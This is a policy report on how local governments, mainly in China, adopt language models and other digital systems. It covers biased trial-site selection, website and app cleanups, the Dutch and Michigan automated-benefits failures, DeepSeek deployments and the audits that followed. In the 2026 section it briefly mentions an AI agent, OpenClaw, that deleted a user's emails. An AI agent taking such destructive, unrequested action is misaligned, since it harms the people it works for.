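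t = (average of trial sites − average of other places) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s² is each group's variance and n is the number of places in it. A t of zero means that trial sites were as rich as the other places, and a value above roughly 2 is hard to attribute to chance. About a quarter of the experiments had only one site, which is too few for the test, so Wang and Yang pooled each of these with four others.

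In 80.7% of the experiments, the trial sites were richer than the other places. In 50.5%, the trial sites differed significantly from the rest at the 10% level. Wealth is only a stand-in for the likelihood of success, but more direct measures gave similar results. Ministries tested farm policies in places with high farm output and tax policies in places with high revenue.

The data do not fit well with two innocent reasons for starting with rich places. One is that a complicated policy may need a capable local government, and the other is that the center may have already decided on the policy and only want to work out the details. But the average t was higher for policies without a timetable for going national (2.95) than for those with one (2.12), even though the center presumably had the most to learn from trials of the former. It was also slightly higher for simple experiments than for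 complex ones. The National Development and Reform Commission, which oversees many of the trials, itself wants sites to be "fairly representative".

Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the selection to politics. Cities joined more experiments when their leaders had better prospects of promotion. When a new minister had previously worked full-time in a province, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments. Cities with recent unrest were less likely to take part, perhaps because the central government did not want a reform to make things worse there.

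#### Trying harder while the center watches

Local leaders also spent more on the policies under trial. Wang and Yang isolated this effect by comparing a county's spending in the relevant policy area, such as agriculture, with its spending in other areas, with other counties' spending, and with earlier and later years. Each additional experiment raised spending in its policy area by about 5%, and by more where leaders had stronger career incentives. Wang and Yang found no such increase in places that had not been trial sites when a policy went national.

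The leaders had good reason to make the effort. Those who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while those who took part in a failed one saw no such increase. Spending is also only the part of their effort that appears in accounts, since a mayor who wants a trial to succeed can assign the best people to it too.

#### Whether the center corrects for this

Wang and Yang tested whether China's central government, as a careful evaluator would, discounts results from trial counties that happened to come into money. They looked for windfalls that had nothing to do with the policy. Chinese counties earn revenue by converting farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on how steep the land is and on national interest rates. If such a windfall doubled a trial county's land revenue in a given year, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely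 to be adopted nationally. They also tested changes of leadership. When a city replaced its leader mid-trial with one whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger, the policy's chances of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

These errors are partial. The central government dropped 46% of the policies it tried, and the test sites became modestly more representative over the years. In the version published in 2025, Wang and Yang call the central government "not fully sophisticated" in reading its experiments, which seems fair.

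The combined result is large, though. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local economic growth fell by 74% when it spread beyond the trial sites. A policy that seemed to add one percentage point to growth in the trial counties could be expected to add about a quarter of a point in the rest of the country. Among the other places, those most like the trial sites gained the most. Since trial sites tend to be rich, learning from them probably produces policies that suit rich places.

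#### How far this applies to language models

The 74% reduction should not be applied to the time savings that a district reports for its chatbot, because Wang and Yang measured economic growth, their data end in 2020, and they could see only experiments that the central government had formally endorsed. A department that quietly installs a model would not appear in their data. The mechanism still applies, since it needs only a visible trial and an official who stands to gain from it.

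The problem also occurs outside China. Wang and Yang cite research by Allcott, who found that an American energy-saving program had chosen unusually favorable sites, and by DellaVigna and Linos, who found that trials by government "nudge units" had smaller effects at scale. They also cite a study that found little positive selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies, so the bias may be weaker where no ministry assigns the trials. But it doesn't disappear, since the places in the Wisconsin survey whose leaders used AI tended to be larger even though nobody had selected them.

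### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A tool saves 20% of staff time in rich districts, which have clean records and good IT support, and 4% in poor ones. Rich districts employ 30% of the country's staff. If every district adopted the tool, the average saving would be:

0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 4% = 8.8%

Now suppose that rich districts make up 80% of the trial. The trial reports:

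0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 4% = 16.8%

Every district measured and reported its savings correctly, but the trial's figure of 16.8% is almost twice what a minister would save by buying licenses for the whole country.

This error is easy to correct if the trial recorded results separately for rich and poor districts. An analyst can weight the two figures by their true shares and recover the 8.8% figure without rerunning the trial. The analyst can't do this if the report gives only the overall average.

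Extra effort during a trial is harder to correct for. Suppose every trial district also borrowed a technician until the trial ended, which added 3 percentage points to the savings in each district. The measured savings would now be 19.8%, and correcting for the mix of districts would lower them to 11.8%. Another 3 points would disappear when the technicians left. Researchers could subtract those points in advance only if someone had recorded that the technicians were there and estimated how much they contributed.

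The same bias can hide failures. A rich district is more likely to have a lawyer who notices an invented court case in a draft letter and removes it before the letter is sent. A poor district with the same tool may send the letter with the error in it. A trial held mostly in rich districts would then make the tool look safe, even though lawyers were catching its errors.

### What a real experiment needs

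A trial can support a decision about other places if it has:

- a defined question, which someone writes down beforehand, such as whether an assistant shortens replies to housing complaints from ten days to five without adding errors;
- a comparison group of similar offices, or similar cases, that go without the tool over the same period;
- recorded results, including the errors, who found them and when;
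- somebody with the power to stop the trial, and a result that would lead them to use it.

Most local use of language models began as a way to finish a task rather than to answer a research question. Kingsland's city manager, for example, wanted an ordinance. The Canadian child welfare project was closer to an experiment, since its researchers asked which parts of a caseworker's job the tools could do.

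A comparison group is hard to find because many public workers already use generative AI on their own. If a ministry gave one district an approved assistant and withheld it from a neighboring district, some staff in the second district would use another chatbot on their phones. The trial would then partly compare one chatbot with another, and the ministry might wrongly conclude that chatbots have no effect.

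Even when US agencies have paid for AI tools, they have often failed to record what they learned from buying them. When staff use personal accounts, there is usually no information from which to make such a record. Failures also go unrecorded when nobody looks for them.

China is best placed to stop a deployment, because a higher authority can order a district to switch a model off. But that authority has to know the model is there, and the national guidelines on these deployments came in 2025, when many districts were already running one. An American or European town can order its own staff to stop using a model, but it may not be able to switch off a feature that a vendor has built in.

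Local agencies are usually just using the tools rather than piloting them, and anything others learn from that use is a by-product.

### Learning from variation that nobody planned

Lessons that emerge as a by-product of local adoption can still be valuable. Heilmann argues for tinkering because he thinks good policymaking stays open to accidental discoveries. Thousands of offices have started using different models, at different times, for different work. No ministry would have dared to design a trial this large, and it would be a waste to ignore the evidence because the offices followed no protocol.

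Wang and Yang give an example of how much researchers can learn from an untidy rollout. From 2003, China let some provinces administer counties directly instead of through cities, which gave those counties more control over their finances. More than 1,100 counties joined over the next decade. Those that joined in the first two years were far richer than average (with a t-statistic as high as 9.1), but by 2007 the counties joining were unusually poor (t = −6.2).

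Because the counties joined at different times, Wang and Yang could compare each one's growth before and after joining. Richer counties benefited and poorer ones did worse. Poorer counties that joined early also did badly, which is evidence against the idea that the early counties gained simply from going first. Wang and Yang estimate that the reform would have had a net effect of about zero if applied to the whole country. A government that looked only at the first two years would have seen a success. China ended the experiment in 2015 without making the reform national.

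This analysis was possible because documents showed when each county had joined and China already collected growth figures for all of them. For language models, records of when each agency started are mostly missing. An office that wanted to help others learn would have to record the date it started, the task, the model and its version, and each error, including who found it and what they did about it. The version matters because vendors replace models without asking, so a tool that failed in March may be running a different model by June. Keeping these records doesn't require a research team. San Jose's form for reporting AI use already collects some of this information, and many agencies have figures on processing times, complaints and appeals that an analyst could compare before and after adoption.

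Enthusiastic offices will still start first, so their results will look better than other offices' would. An analyst can adjust for size and wealth, as in the invented example, but not easily for enthusiasm. A state with a central contract could avoid this bias by choosing at random which agencies receive the tool first. Every agency would eventually get it, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, though their staff might already be using similar tools privately.

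Errors are the harder problem, because an office can log only the ones it notices. Someone other than the user therefore has to recheck a random sample of the output, including in offices that report no trouble. By Callander and Harstad's reasoning, a single town will rarely pay for this, since most of the benefit goes to other towns. The money therefore probably has to come from a state, a ministry or an association of municipalities.

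## What happened in earlier waves of government websites, apps and automated decisions?

China's central government has paid for this kind of checking before, when it inspected local governments' websites. Agencies there had been building websites, and later phone apps, for years before anyone above them made a full count. American federal agencies likewise built data centers for years before a full count. The damage from these websites, apps and data centers was mostly wasted money and staff time. Automated benefits systems in the Netherlands and Michigan, however, took money from people who had done nothing wrong, and the victims noticed the errors long before officials admitted them.

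### China counts its websites

In March 2015 the State Council's General Office ordered the first national census of government websites. Chongqing's municipal government office (2015) sent its districts the order, the timetable and the national scoring table. Local offices first listed their sites, then checked them and fixed the faults by August. From June, the General Office scanned sites automatically, had people recheck the results, and opened a mailbox where the public could report problems.

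A site failed outright if it had any one of five faults:

- its home page did not open within 15 seconds on at least 5% of visits during a week of checks;
- nobody had updated the home page for two weeks;
- too many sections were out of date or empty (five empty ones were enough);
- it contained a serious error, such as a national leader's name written wrongly, or fabricated, violent or pornographic material;
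- a question from the public had gone unanswered for more than three months in the past year.

The remaining sites lost points for smaller faults and failed if they lost more than 40. A site lost one point for each inaccurate entry in a guide to a public service, so it could give residents 40 wrong instructions and still pass if it had no other faults and nobody judged the errors to be fabrications. This scoring was good at finding abandoned sites but poor at finding misleading ones. It would have given a fairly high score to a chatbot that answered every question instantly but got many of them wrong.

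Chinese agencies had reported 85,890 government websites by July 7, 2015, 82,674 of them local, according to Xinhuanet's *我国首次摸清全国政府网站“家底”总数超8.5万个* (2015). The central government had not previously known the total. The worst sites mostly belonged to counties and the levels below them, which had too few people to maintain them. In December, the State Council (2015) announced a final count of 84,094. Governments had shut 16,049 of these, or 19%, and still had to restructure another 1,592. China Daily's *Zombie websites reflect officials' dated outlook* (2015) reports that about 66,000 sites were updated regularly. That is almost exactly the final count minus the sites that were shut or awaiting restructuring, so it is probably not a separate measurement of quality.

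The census missed or passed some sites that nobody was updating. In June 2016, the State Council's General Office (2016) checked 746 randomly chosen sites and failed 112. Nobody had updated one county office's site in Yunnan for over six years, a period that included the entire census.

Repeated checks had more effect. By early 2017 only 43,143 sites were still running, about half the number in the census, and 92% of those inspected passed, according to the State Council (2017). The State Council's *Results released for spot check on govt websites* (2018) reports that the pass rate was 95% in the first quarter of 2018 and that 272 officials were in trouble over sites that failed.

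The public reported relatively few faults on Yunnan's government websites. By September 2017 the province had closed or merged 4,010 sites, 87% of its total, according to its government office (2017). Nearly all of the remaining 602 had a button on the home page for reporting errors. The province counted 64 valid messages that agencies had answered, while its own inspectors failed 88 sites in one quarter. The two numbers don't measure the same faults, but the reporting buttons clearly couldn't replace inspection.

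### Too many apps

While Beijing was closing websites, local departments were building apps and setting up work groups on WeChat, China's main messaging service. China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024) describes a village official in Hunan who was glad to have fewer WeChat groups to monitor, because that left time to visit struggling residents.

Chinese officials call this kind of digital formalism "formalism at the fingertips". In December 2023 the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body responsible for internet policy, issued rules against it in *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见*. Before approving a new app, reviewers must check whether it duplicates an existing app or could be added to one as a module. Agencies may not set installation quotas or demand needless screenshots as proof of work, and they generally may not make users check in daily or compete for points. They must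 shut down apps that hardly anyone uses.

The rules also call for every app to have a section where users can complain about formalism. Provincial offices assess themselves and report to Beijing, which makes its own spot checks and can refer serious cases to the Party's discipline inspectors. The Commission gave governments one to two years to set up these controls and three to five years to make them routine.

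Researchers have generally been skeptical of campaigns against formalism. Some find that the results fade once the campaign ends. Others find that the campaigns have no results and can even increase formalism, because local offices produce paperwork to satisfy them, and the offices' direct superiors overlook this because they depend on the offices for other work.

Zhang, Gan and Guo (2025), in *专项整治治理基层数字形式主义何以有效* (Sun Yat-sen University's *Journal of Public Administration*), examined a campaign that seems to have worked in a county-level city in Zhejiang, a rich coastal province. They call it City A. They visited repeatedly, interviewed officials from the campaign office down to the villages, joined an inspection, and read the discipline commission's files. They also made short visits to three neighboring counties and cities to check what they had heard.

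Departments in City A, and sometimes sections within one department, had each built their own apps. Town governments had someone whose job included keeping the passwords. People on income support had to log in to one app every month and scan their faces. Many were too ill or disabled to use a smartphone, so village officials did it for them. Another app came with monthly quotas for reported problems that were so high that staff invented some. An interviewee described safety inspectors kicking cigarette butts around a factory so they could report them, and officials sticking illegal flyers on a pole, photographing them and tearing them down.

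In January 2023 the higher-level city surveyed one of City A's subdistricts about this, and the report reached the provincial discipline commission. The campaign began the next month. Staff from the Party committee's office, the discipline commission and the data bureau asked towns which apps they used, then negotiated with each department over every app, with three outside experts present. By the end of July, the number of apps that City A had built had fallen from 218 to 105, and the number that towns and villages had to use had fallen from 63 to 18.

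Zhang, Gan and Guo attribute the success mainly to who ran the campaign. The discipline commission was independent of the departments it investigated, so it had little reason to cover for them, and it could punish them. It reprimanded eight units for not taking the work seriously and publicly named 27 as slow. The data bureau contributed technical knowledge. It could use its logs to spot, for example, an employee who logged in constantly without doing any work, probably to raise an activity score. The bureau had rules for reviewing and retiring apps before 2023, but it lacked the power to make other departments follow them.

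The gains lasted at least into the following year. City A approved 37 new app projects in 2024, down from 78 in 2023 and 89 in 2022. It also closed or merged more than 20 further apps in the first half of 2024. The campaign left some problems unsolved. For example, the police still would not share basic population data, so village staff kept collecting it door to door.

The evidence that staff were better off is weaker. The discipline commission asked the heads of 580 villages and communities about their workload, and 94.5% said it had clearly fallen. But the commission had run the campaign itself and can end an official's career. The researchers had no large before-and-after survey of their own, and they acknowledge that six months is a short follow-up. City A is also one of China's hundred richest counties, so poorer places might not get the same results, for the reasons Wang and Yang give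 about trial sites.

It is unclear from national figures whether the wider campaign is working. *Progress made in fight against formalism* (Zhang Yi, 2025) reports that discipline inspectors investigated nearly 92,000 cases of formalism of all kinds from January to November 2024, compared with 46,000 the previous year. The increase could reflect more formalism or more inspection. An article in the statistics bureau's newspaper, *减负增效添干劲 实干担当谱新篇* (2026), reports that central departments cut the forms they send to towns and villages by 57.2% in 2025, and that 91.7% of surveyed public employees were satisfied with efforts against formalism. It also acknowledges that some officials still work around the rules.

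*数字政府建设发展研究报告(2025年)* (2025), from the government research institute CAICT, finds that some places still build duplicate systems, pursue high launch rates and then neglect what they have launched. In early 2026, China Electronics News (2026) reported another set of measures on government apps. The central government now applies the same principle of shared building to language models.

### American agencies lose count of their data centers

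In 2009 the White House budget office reported that federal servers were using as little as 5% of their capacity. The next year it told agencies to list all their data centers and close the ones they did not need. *Data Center Optimization* (2023), by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes this effort. Like China's census, the effort began as a request from the central government to agencies that had built freely for years, but the budget office could not shut down a department's servers on its own.

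Some agencies left data centers out of their initial reports, and by late 2015 GAO had added about 2,000 of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2015). Data centers should be among the easiest kinds of technology to count because they fill physical rooms and have electricity bills, while listing every chatbot in use is much harder.

| Date of count | Data centers identified | Closed so far |
|---|---|---|
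| GAO's 2016 report | 10,584 | 3,125 (30%) |
| August 2018 | 12,166 | 6,250 (51%) |

The first row comes from Route Fifty's *Agencies make progress on data center consolidation* (2016) and the second from Mission Critical's *Colocation and the Federal Government*. Agencies identified nearly 1,600 more centers between the two counts, while closing thousands. Treating the early total as complete would have made the cleanup look further along than it was.

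A law that Congress passed in December 2014 probably kept the work going. It required agencies to report savings and GAO to review their lists every year. GAO has made 126 recommendations since 2016, and agencies had carried out 110 of them by early 2023. Agencies reported $6.6 billion in savings and avoided costs for fiscal years 2012 to 2021. GAO compared records with one another but did not visit the centers or independently validate the savings.

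Agencies found it harder to run their remaining data centers efficiently than to close surplus ones. According to GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019), only two of the agencies reviewed planned to meet the government's efficiency targets for September 2018, such as limits on how long servers sit unused. The legal mandate for the effort lapsed in October 2022, twelve years after it began.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

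The Dutch tax authority paid parents childcare benefits in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to them. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications its staff should examine. The model was only part of what went wrong, because investigators also treated every client of a suspect childcare agency as a suspect. The authority and the courts read the law so strictly that a parent who could not prove a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which often came to tens of thousands of euros.

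In 2014 the authority stopped paying several hundred families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Each family knew at once that its payments had stopped. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, could see that this was happening to all of them and took up their cases.

The National Ombudsman investigated the parents' complaints and concluded in August 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families too harshly and should compensate them. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, had recommended compensation in a memo that March. Her superiors did not act on it, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, and in June 2019 the responsible junior minister acknowledged that the authority had wronged the Eindhoven parents.

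A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. By then it had promised each wronged parent €30,000, but officials were still working through claims in 2025.

The model's part in this came out separately, in July 2020, when the Dutch data protection authority reported that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as a sign of risk, and called this discriminatory. The parents could tell that the tax authority was treating them unfairly, but they could not have known how it had scored their applications. Since the scandal, the Netherlands has expanded its public registers of government algorithms, which are meant to make such systems visible earlier.

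### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that let it accuse people of fraud and find them guilty without any employee looking at the case. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of employers. If an employer reported only a three-month total for someone's pay, MiDAS could spread it evenly across the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February would then appear to have been earning while unemployed.

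The system sent such people a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they did not answer in time, it recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. It collected the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first learned of the accusation when the agency took their refund.

Claimants appealed, and their lawyers noticed that the cases looked alike. A group of claimants sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August but did not yet concede that most of the earlier findings were wrong. In December 2016 it disclosed that it had reviewed 22,427 of those findings and reversed 93%.

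The agency finished its review in August 2017:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% |

Human involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But 44% of the findings that involved an employee were still wrong, which is a terrible error rate. This should worry any agency whose only safeguard for a chatbot is a person looking at the output.

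The agency refunded about $21 million. People whose money it had seized kept suing for damages, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

| | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Risk model from 2013; Eindhoven payments stopped in 2014 | October 2013 |
| First complaint | Parents' objections in 2014 | Claimants' appeals, then a lawsuit in April 2015 |
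| First detector | Parents and their lawyer | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Official admission | June 2019 | December 2016 |
| Repair | Payments promised in December 2020, still incomplete in 2025 | Automation stopped in August 2015; refunds by 2017; settlement in 2022 |
| From start to admission | About five years from the stopped payments | Just over three years |

In both cases, most of the delay came after people had noticed the problem. Those affected knew within weeks or months that something was wrong, but officials did not believe them for years.

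### What carries over to language models

Both benefits systems were official projects of large agencies with budgets, technical staff and legal departments, so they are not evidence that bottom-up adoption is more dangerous than the usual kind. If anything, they suggest that approval by a central body does not guarantee that a system is safe.

The biggest difference is that investigators of the earlier systems could find what they needed to check. The State Council could scan a website from Beijing because every site has a public address. Michigan could recheck 62,784 findings because each had a case file and the agency knew which ones MiDAS had made. If a caseworker had instead pasted claimants' records into a free chatbot and copied its conclusions into letters, the letters would still be on file, but nothing in them would distinguish the chatbot's conclusions from the caseworker's own.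 If the agency learned about the chatbot at all, it would have to recheck everything the caseworker had sent.

Patterns of error would also be harder to spot with a language model. MiDAS made the same mistake thousands of times, so a lawyer with a dozen clients could recognize it. A language model may give two people with the same problem different answers, depending on how someone worded the question, and each error can look like one employee's carelessness.

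Victims may also have less reason to complain. A demand for thousands of dollars sends people to a lawyer, and they can appeal it because it is a formal decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells a resident not to bother applying for a benefit, the resident loses money without knowing it and has no decision to appeal.

Informal use by one employee usually affects fewer people than a statewide system. Anyone can send a chatbot on a city's public website the same questions every week and compare the answers with the rules, so inspectors could check it much as China inspected websites. They would need a better scoring table than the one from 2015, one that counts wrong answers far more heavily than slow ones.

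When staff use a chatbot internally, an agency could save each prompt and answer in the case file to allow a review like Michigan's. This would cost very little, but it depends on staff using the chatbot openly.

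## How does China's central government check local deployments, and what has it found?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and local governments began installing it within weeks. Thome (2025) reports in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* that by early March the think tank Zhiding had counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed it. The central government had not yet announced whether it would use the model itself.

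An error could do much more harm in some of these systems than in others. Beijing's city government launched an assistant that answers companies' questions about registration and forms, where bad advice might waste a company's afternoon. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, put DeepSeek into a chatbot, its complaints hotline and the system that dispatches emergency services. The dispatch system could help save lives by recommending first aid, according to a city official, but bad first aid can kill someone.

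In *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, Li, Ruan and Wu count more than 100 public bodies using DeepSeek and describe their list as incomplete. The count probably misses offices that installed the model without announcing it.

### Why local governments moved so fast

One motive was imitation. Li and colleagues describe an attitude of "you've launched it, so I'll launch it too", with little thought about what the model was for, and say that a few places exaggerated their results. They also warn against spending to gain short-term political credit. All three work for a company that sells government chatbots, so they have an interest in telling officials that plain DeepSeek is not enough. But their account fits Wang and Yang's finding that Chinese cities join more policy trials when their leaders have better prospects of promotion.

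Low cost was another motive, but using the model can cost more than it first appears. Its files are free, but some governments spent heavily on computing equipment before working out whether they needed it. Li and colleagues warn that such systems may need upgrading or rebuilding within months. They also mention an office where AI made part of an approval process much faster, but total costs rose because the office had to add staff to check the results.

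According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, China's leaders responded to DeepSeek's success by encouraging local governments to speed up their use of AI. But no central body had chosen or reviewed the individual systems.

### Futian's guardians

Futian, a district of Shenzhen, drew wide attention in February 2025 by using 70 "AI employees" for 240 kinds of task. Xinhua's *“AI数智员工”将带来哪些变革？* (2025) describes how one was used in a compensation dispute between an employer and a man who had broken his leg at work. Staff at the district's arbitration office uploaded the hearing transcript, the disability assessment and the injury certificate. The system looked up the relevant rules and extracted key facts such as the amount of compensation. Staff then checked and adjusted these, and the system produced the written award.

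The whole process, including the human check, took less than four minutes, compared with more than four hours by hand. Four minutes is probably long enough to confirm that the figures match the documents, but not to consider whether the system applied the right rule.

Departments appoint a guardian for each AI employee they use. The guardian directs the AI's work and is accountable if something goes wrong. Futian also wrote interim rules on technical standards, permitted uses, security and supervision.

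The guardian rule settles who is responsible, which had worried local staff. One of them asked Xinhua's reporters whether a program that hallucinates could understand what residents want, and who would be to blame for a mistake. The rule is less useful for detecting mistakes, because guardians who report one are reporting their own failure. Guardians also work for the department that wanted the tool, unlike the independent discipline commission that cleaned up City A's apps.

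Xinhua reports, without giving a source, that the AI employees' error rate in document processing is no more than 5%, and that the share of residents' requests sent to the right office rose from 70% to 95%. That would be a big improvement, but one request in twenty would still go to the wrong office.

### The guidelines of October 2025

About nine months after R1 appeared, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China) and its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) published national guidance on government use of such models. Their *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) suggest 13 uses, from drafting documents to predicting disasters.

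For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting, departments should use only models that are established on the market and filed by their developers with the cyberspace regulator. For specialized work such as law enforcement, they may train their own. Filing is a check on the model but not on how a town uses it, so a filed model can still give residents outdated rules.

The guidelines also set out who should run the models. Provinces may run them centrally and offer them to the governments below, and cities should follow their province's requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them, and should not build their own. Futian ranks as a county, so another Shenzhen district that wanted to copy it today would be expected to use the city's systems. The guidelines do not specify what should happen to models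 that districts had already installed.

A shared model makes mistakes more uniform. If a provincial chatbot misstates a pension rule, residents of every county may get the same wrong answer. Such an error would do more harm than one county's mistake, but it would also be easier to spot, as the repeated errors of Michigan's MiDAS system were.

Each province should keep a "unified ledger" of its computing power, models and datasets, so the State Council might not need to do another count like its website census. But the ledger covers only resources on government networks, so it would not record an official's use of a public chatbot on a phone.

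Once a system is in use, the model is allowed only to assist staff. Departments must display warnings about its limits and label what it produces. When a system serves the public, they must also review its content, for example by having staff read the answers, filtering them automatically, or comparing the answers of several models. Comparing models catches an error only when their answers differ, and models that learned from the same outdated web page may all repeat its mistake.

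Departments should test a system before launch, including the text it generates and the data connected to it. After launch, they should monitor its accuracy, keep logs and audit them regularly, collect users' feedback, and install "guardrails" to stop staff from entering secrets. A department that did all this would probably catch many of its own errors, but it would not have to publish what it found, so other places might never learn from it.

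### Which rules are binding

The two agencies describe the guidelines as "a work orientation and basic reference" and set no penalties for ignoring them, but some of the requirements repeat laws or Party rules that are binding.

| What the guidelines ask for | Binding rule behind it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing and security assessment of models | Interim Measures for generative AI services | The Cyberspace Administration |
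| No secrets in unclassified models | Secrecy Law, Article 31; Criminal Law, Article 398 | Secrecy and state security authorities, courts |
| No systems built for show or imposed on staff | Party and government rules against formalism | Higher authorities and Party discipline inspectors |
| Counties use the model of the level above | None named | Higher-level governments, through orders and funding |
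| Content review, log audits, accuracy monitoring | None named | Mostly the department itself |

Guizhou Radio and Television's *员工用AI干活，公司能不能事后翻脸说“你泄密了”？* (2026) explains that Article 31 of China's secrecy law forbids anyone to store or process state secrets on an unclassified system, and that a serious leak can be a crime even if it was accidental. The law covers an official who pastes a secret document into a chatbot, whether or not it mentions AI.

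The rules are less clear for internal material that is not secret. The same article describes a Beijing insurance company that dismissed an employee for uploading internal audit figures to an AI tool. The court sided with the employee, partly because the company had never explicitly banned such tools or trained staff to use them. The company was a private employer, but a government office without its own rule on AI tools might also struggle to punish an employee.

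The checks most likely to catch a wrong answer have the weakest legal basis. An office that skips content review breaks no rule named in the guidelines, and usually nobody outside the office is responsible for noticing. It would also be hard to make offices keep models in an assistive role, because the guidelines don't define how much of the work an official must do. The Carnegie Endowment points out that even the Cyberspace Administration's binding rules on algorithms contained duties too vague to enforce, such as spreading "positive energy".

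The guidelines matter even without a penalty, because they come from two powerful agencies and Chinese officials depend on the level above for money and promotion. They probably work best on things a superior can easily see, such as whether a county has bought its own servers.

### What followed in 2026

By March 2026, central authorities were worried about AI agents. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta employee's emails, had become a craze in China. Government agencies and state-owned companies received notices warning them not to install it on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several had to report any existing installations to their superiors so that the software could be checked and possibly removed. Meanwhile, local governments had been offering grants to startups that built OpenClaw apps, Fortune (2026)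 reports.

The notices depended on offices admitting what they had installed. Outsiders could find some of the installed agents by scanning the internet, because many were publicly exposed. China Daily reported that an information security center under the Ministry of Public Security warned about this exposure on March 13. Agents behind a firewall are harder to find from outside.

Three departments issued national guidance listing 19 typical uses of agents, according to a Xinhua report on the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's website. The central government therefore did not oppose agents in general. The report describes an agent in Wuhan's Qiaokou district. A neighborhood worker types in a resident's request, and the agent drafts a reply based on local policy, classifies the request, and creates and assigns a work order. If the agent misclassifies the request, the work order goes to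 the wrong people, who may not realize it was meant for someone else.

In December 2026 nine departments announced a program to build "city-governance agents" by 2030, starting with pilot cities, according to CCTV.com's *9部门联合部署“人工智能+城市治理”行动 “城市治理智能体”要来了* (2026). The program is closer to the experimentation under hierarchy that Heilmann describes than the rush of early 2025 was, because the center now chooses the trial sites. It could also repeat the positive selection that Wang and Yang found, unless the departments choose ordinary cities as well as rich ones.

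Guangdong, at least, seems to be building the shared platforms described in the guidelines. Guangzhou launched a government AI hub with 28 agents in July (Wang Ziyu, *广州发布“穗智政”政务人工智能中枢，上线28个智能体*, 2026), and the province released a set of AI tools for its officials in August (People's Daily, *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步*, 2026). Shared models might reduce duplicate spending on servers, but departments could still build overlapping agents on them, just as City A's departments once built overlapping apps.

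#### Lists of government AI

Shenzhen publishes something close to an inventory of its government AI uses. In July 2026 it released the first of three lists planned for the year, with 15 uses (Fan, 2026, *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景 人机协同服务新形态将不断涌现*). One tool will help assess teachers for professional titles, and another will handle work-injury cases. The traffic police are using a language model to score the safety risks of e-bike riders, companies, roads and areas. Risk scoring also played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, so it would be useful to know how the police tested their model.

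An earlier Shenzhen list gives the agency behind each use, a description, and a contact person's name and telephone number, so outsiders at least know whom to ask. But the list has no column for test results or errors, and the descriptions read like advertisements. One entry describes a legal advice service for about 500,000 people involved in labor disputes as a system that other provinces could adopt with only local adjustments.

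Tsinghua University researchers gathered more than 200 examples of government AI for a report in November 2026, according to Guangming Online. The examples are successes that government departments themselves recommended, so they can't show how often such systems fail. The researchers argue that a system should answer only when it has a source, that people should be able to trace each answer to that source, and that human review of AI's work should be permanent.

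### What auditors found

Audit offices check local spending more systematically than any other body. In August 2026, Shenzhen's audit bureau reported to the city's legislature on the 2025 budget year, the first year in which the city could have spent much on DeepSeek.

It found a good deal of wasted technology:

- Part of one project was sitting idle, and accounted for about 16% of the project's cost.
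- Another project had produced three systems that then went unused, including one that staff abandoned after little more than a year.
- Four more systems, from three projects, performed poorly because they were often offline or reached few users.
- The city approved one project in both 2024 and 2025, although it had trouble connecting to the provincial platform and never delivered its service.
- Four projects ended early or fell behind because officials had done too little research beforehand.

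Poor planning seems to explain much of this. Shenzhen budgeted 1.455 billion yuan for government IT projects in 2025 but did not assign 878 million of it to any specific project. At the end of the year, the finance department took back 132 million that was still unassigned. Departments with unassigned money have a reason to buy whatever is fashionable, though the auditors do not say that this happened.

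The auditors also found that two departments and three of their subordinate units had split purchases worth 14.78 million yuan into smaller ones to avoid an open tender. The finding is about purchasing in general, and the report does not say that any of the money was spent on software. It does show that Chinese agencies sometimes keep purchases below the tender threshold deliberately, whereas most of the small AI purchases in American cities just happened to be cheap.

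It is hard to tell how long these problems lasted or who noticed them first. The project that the city approved twice ended in March 2026, five months before the auditors reported, so either the auditors raised the problem during their work or someone else had already noticed it. Even so, by the time an annual audit describes a chatbot from the previous year, the department may have replaced its model several times.

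Shenzhen's record of fixing problems is better documented. The previous year's audit gave departments 235 items to fix. By the end of July 2026 they had fixed 181 of them, or 77%, and made some progress on another 31, which leaves 23 unaccounted for. The city had also disciplined 19 people. These figures cover everything from rent collection to roadworks, so the share fixed for IT projects could be higher or lower.

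The report contains nothing about language models, even though Shenzhen has promoted government AI as eagerly as any city in China. The auditors came closest when they examined the city's public hotline. Awkward voice menus and difficulty in reaching a person accounted for 13.45% of complaints. A separate social insurance line connected only 49% of calls. The auditors did not report whether callers received correct answers.

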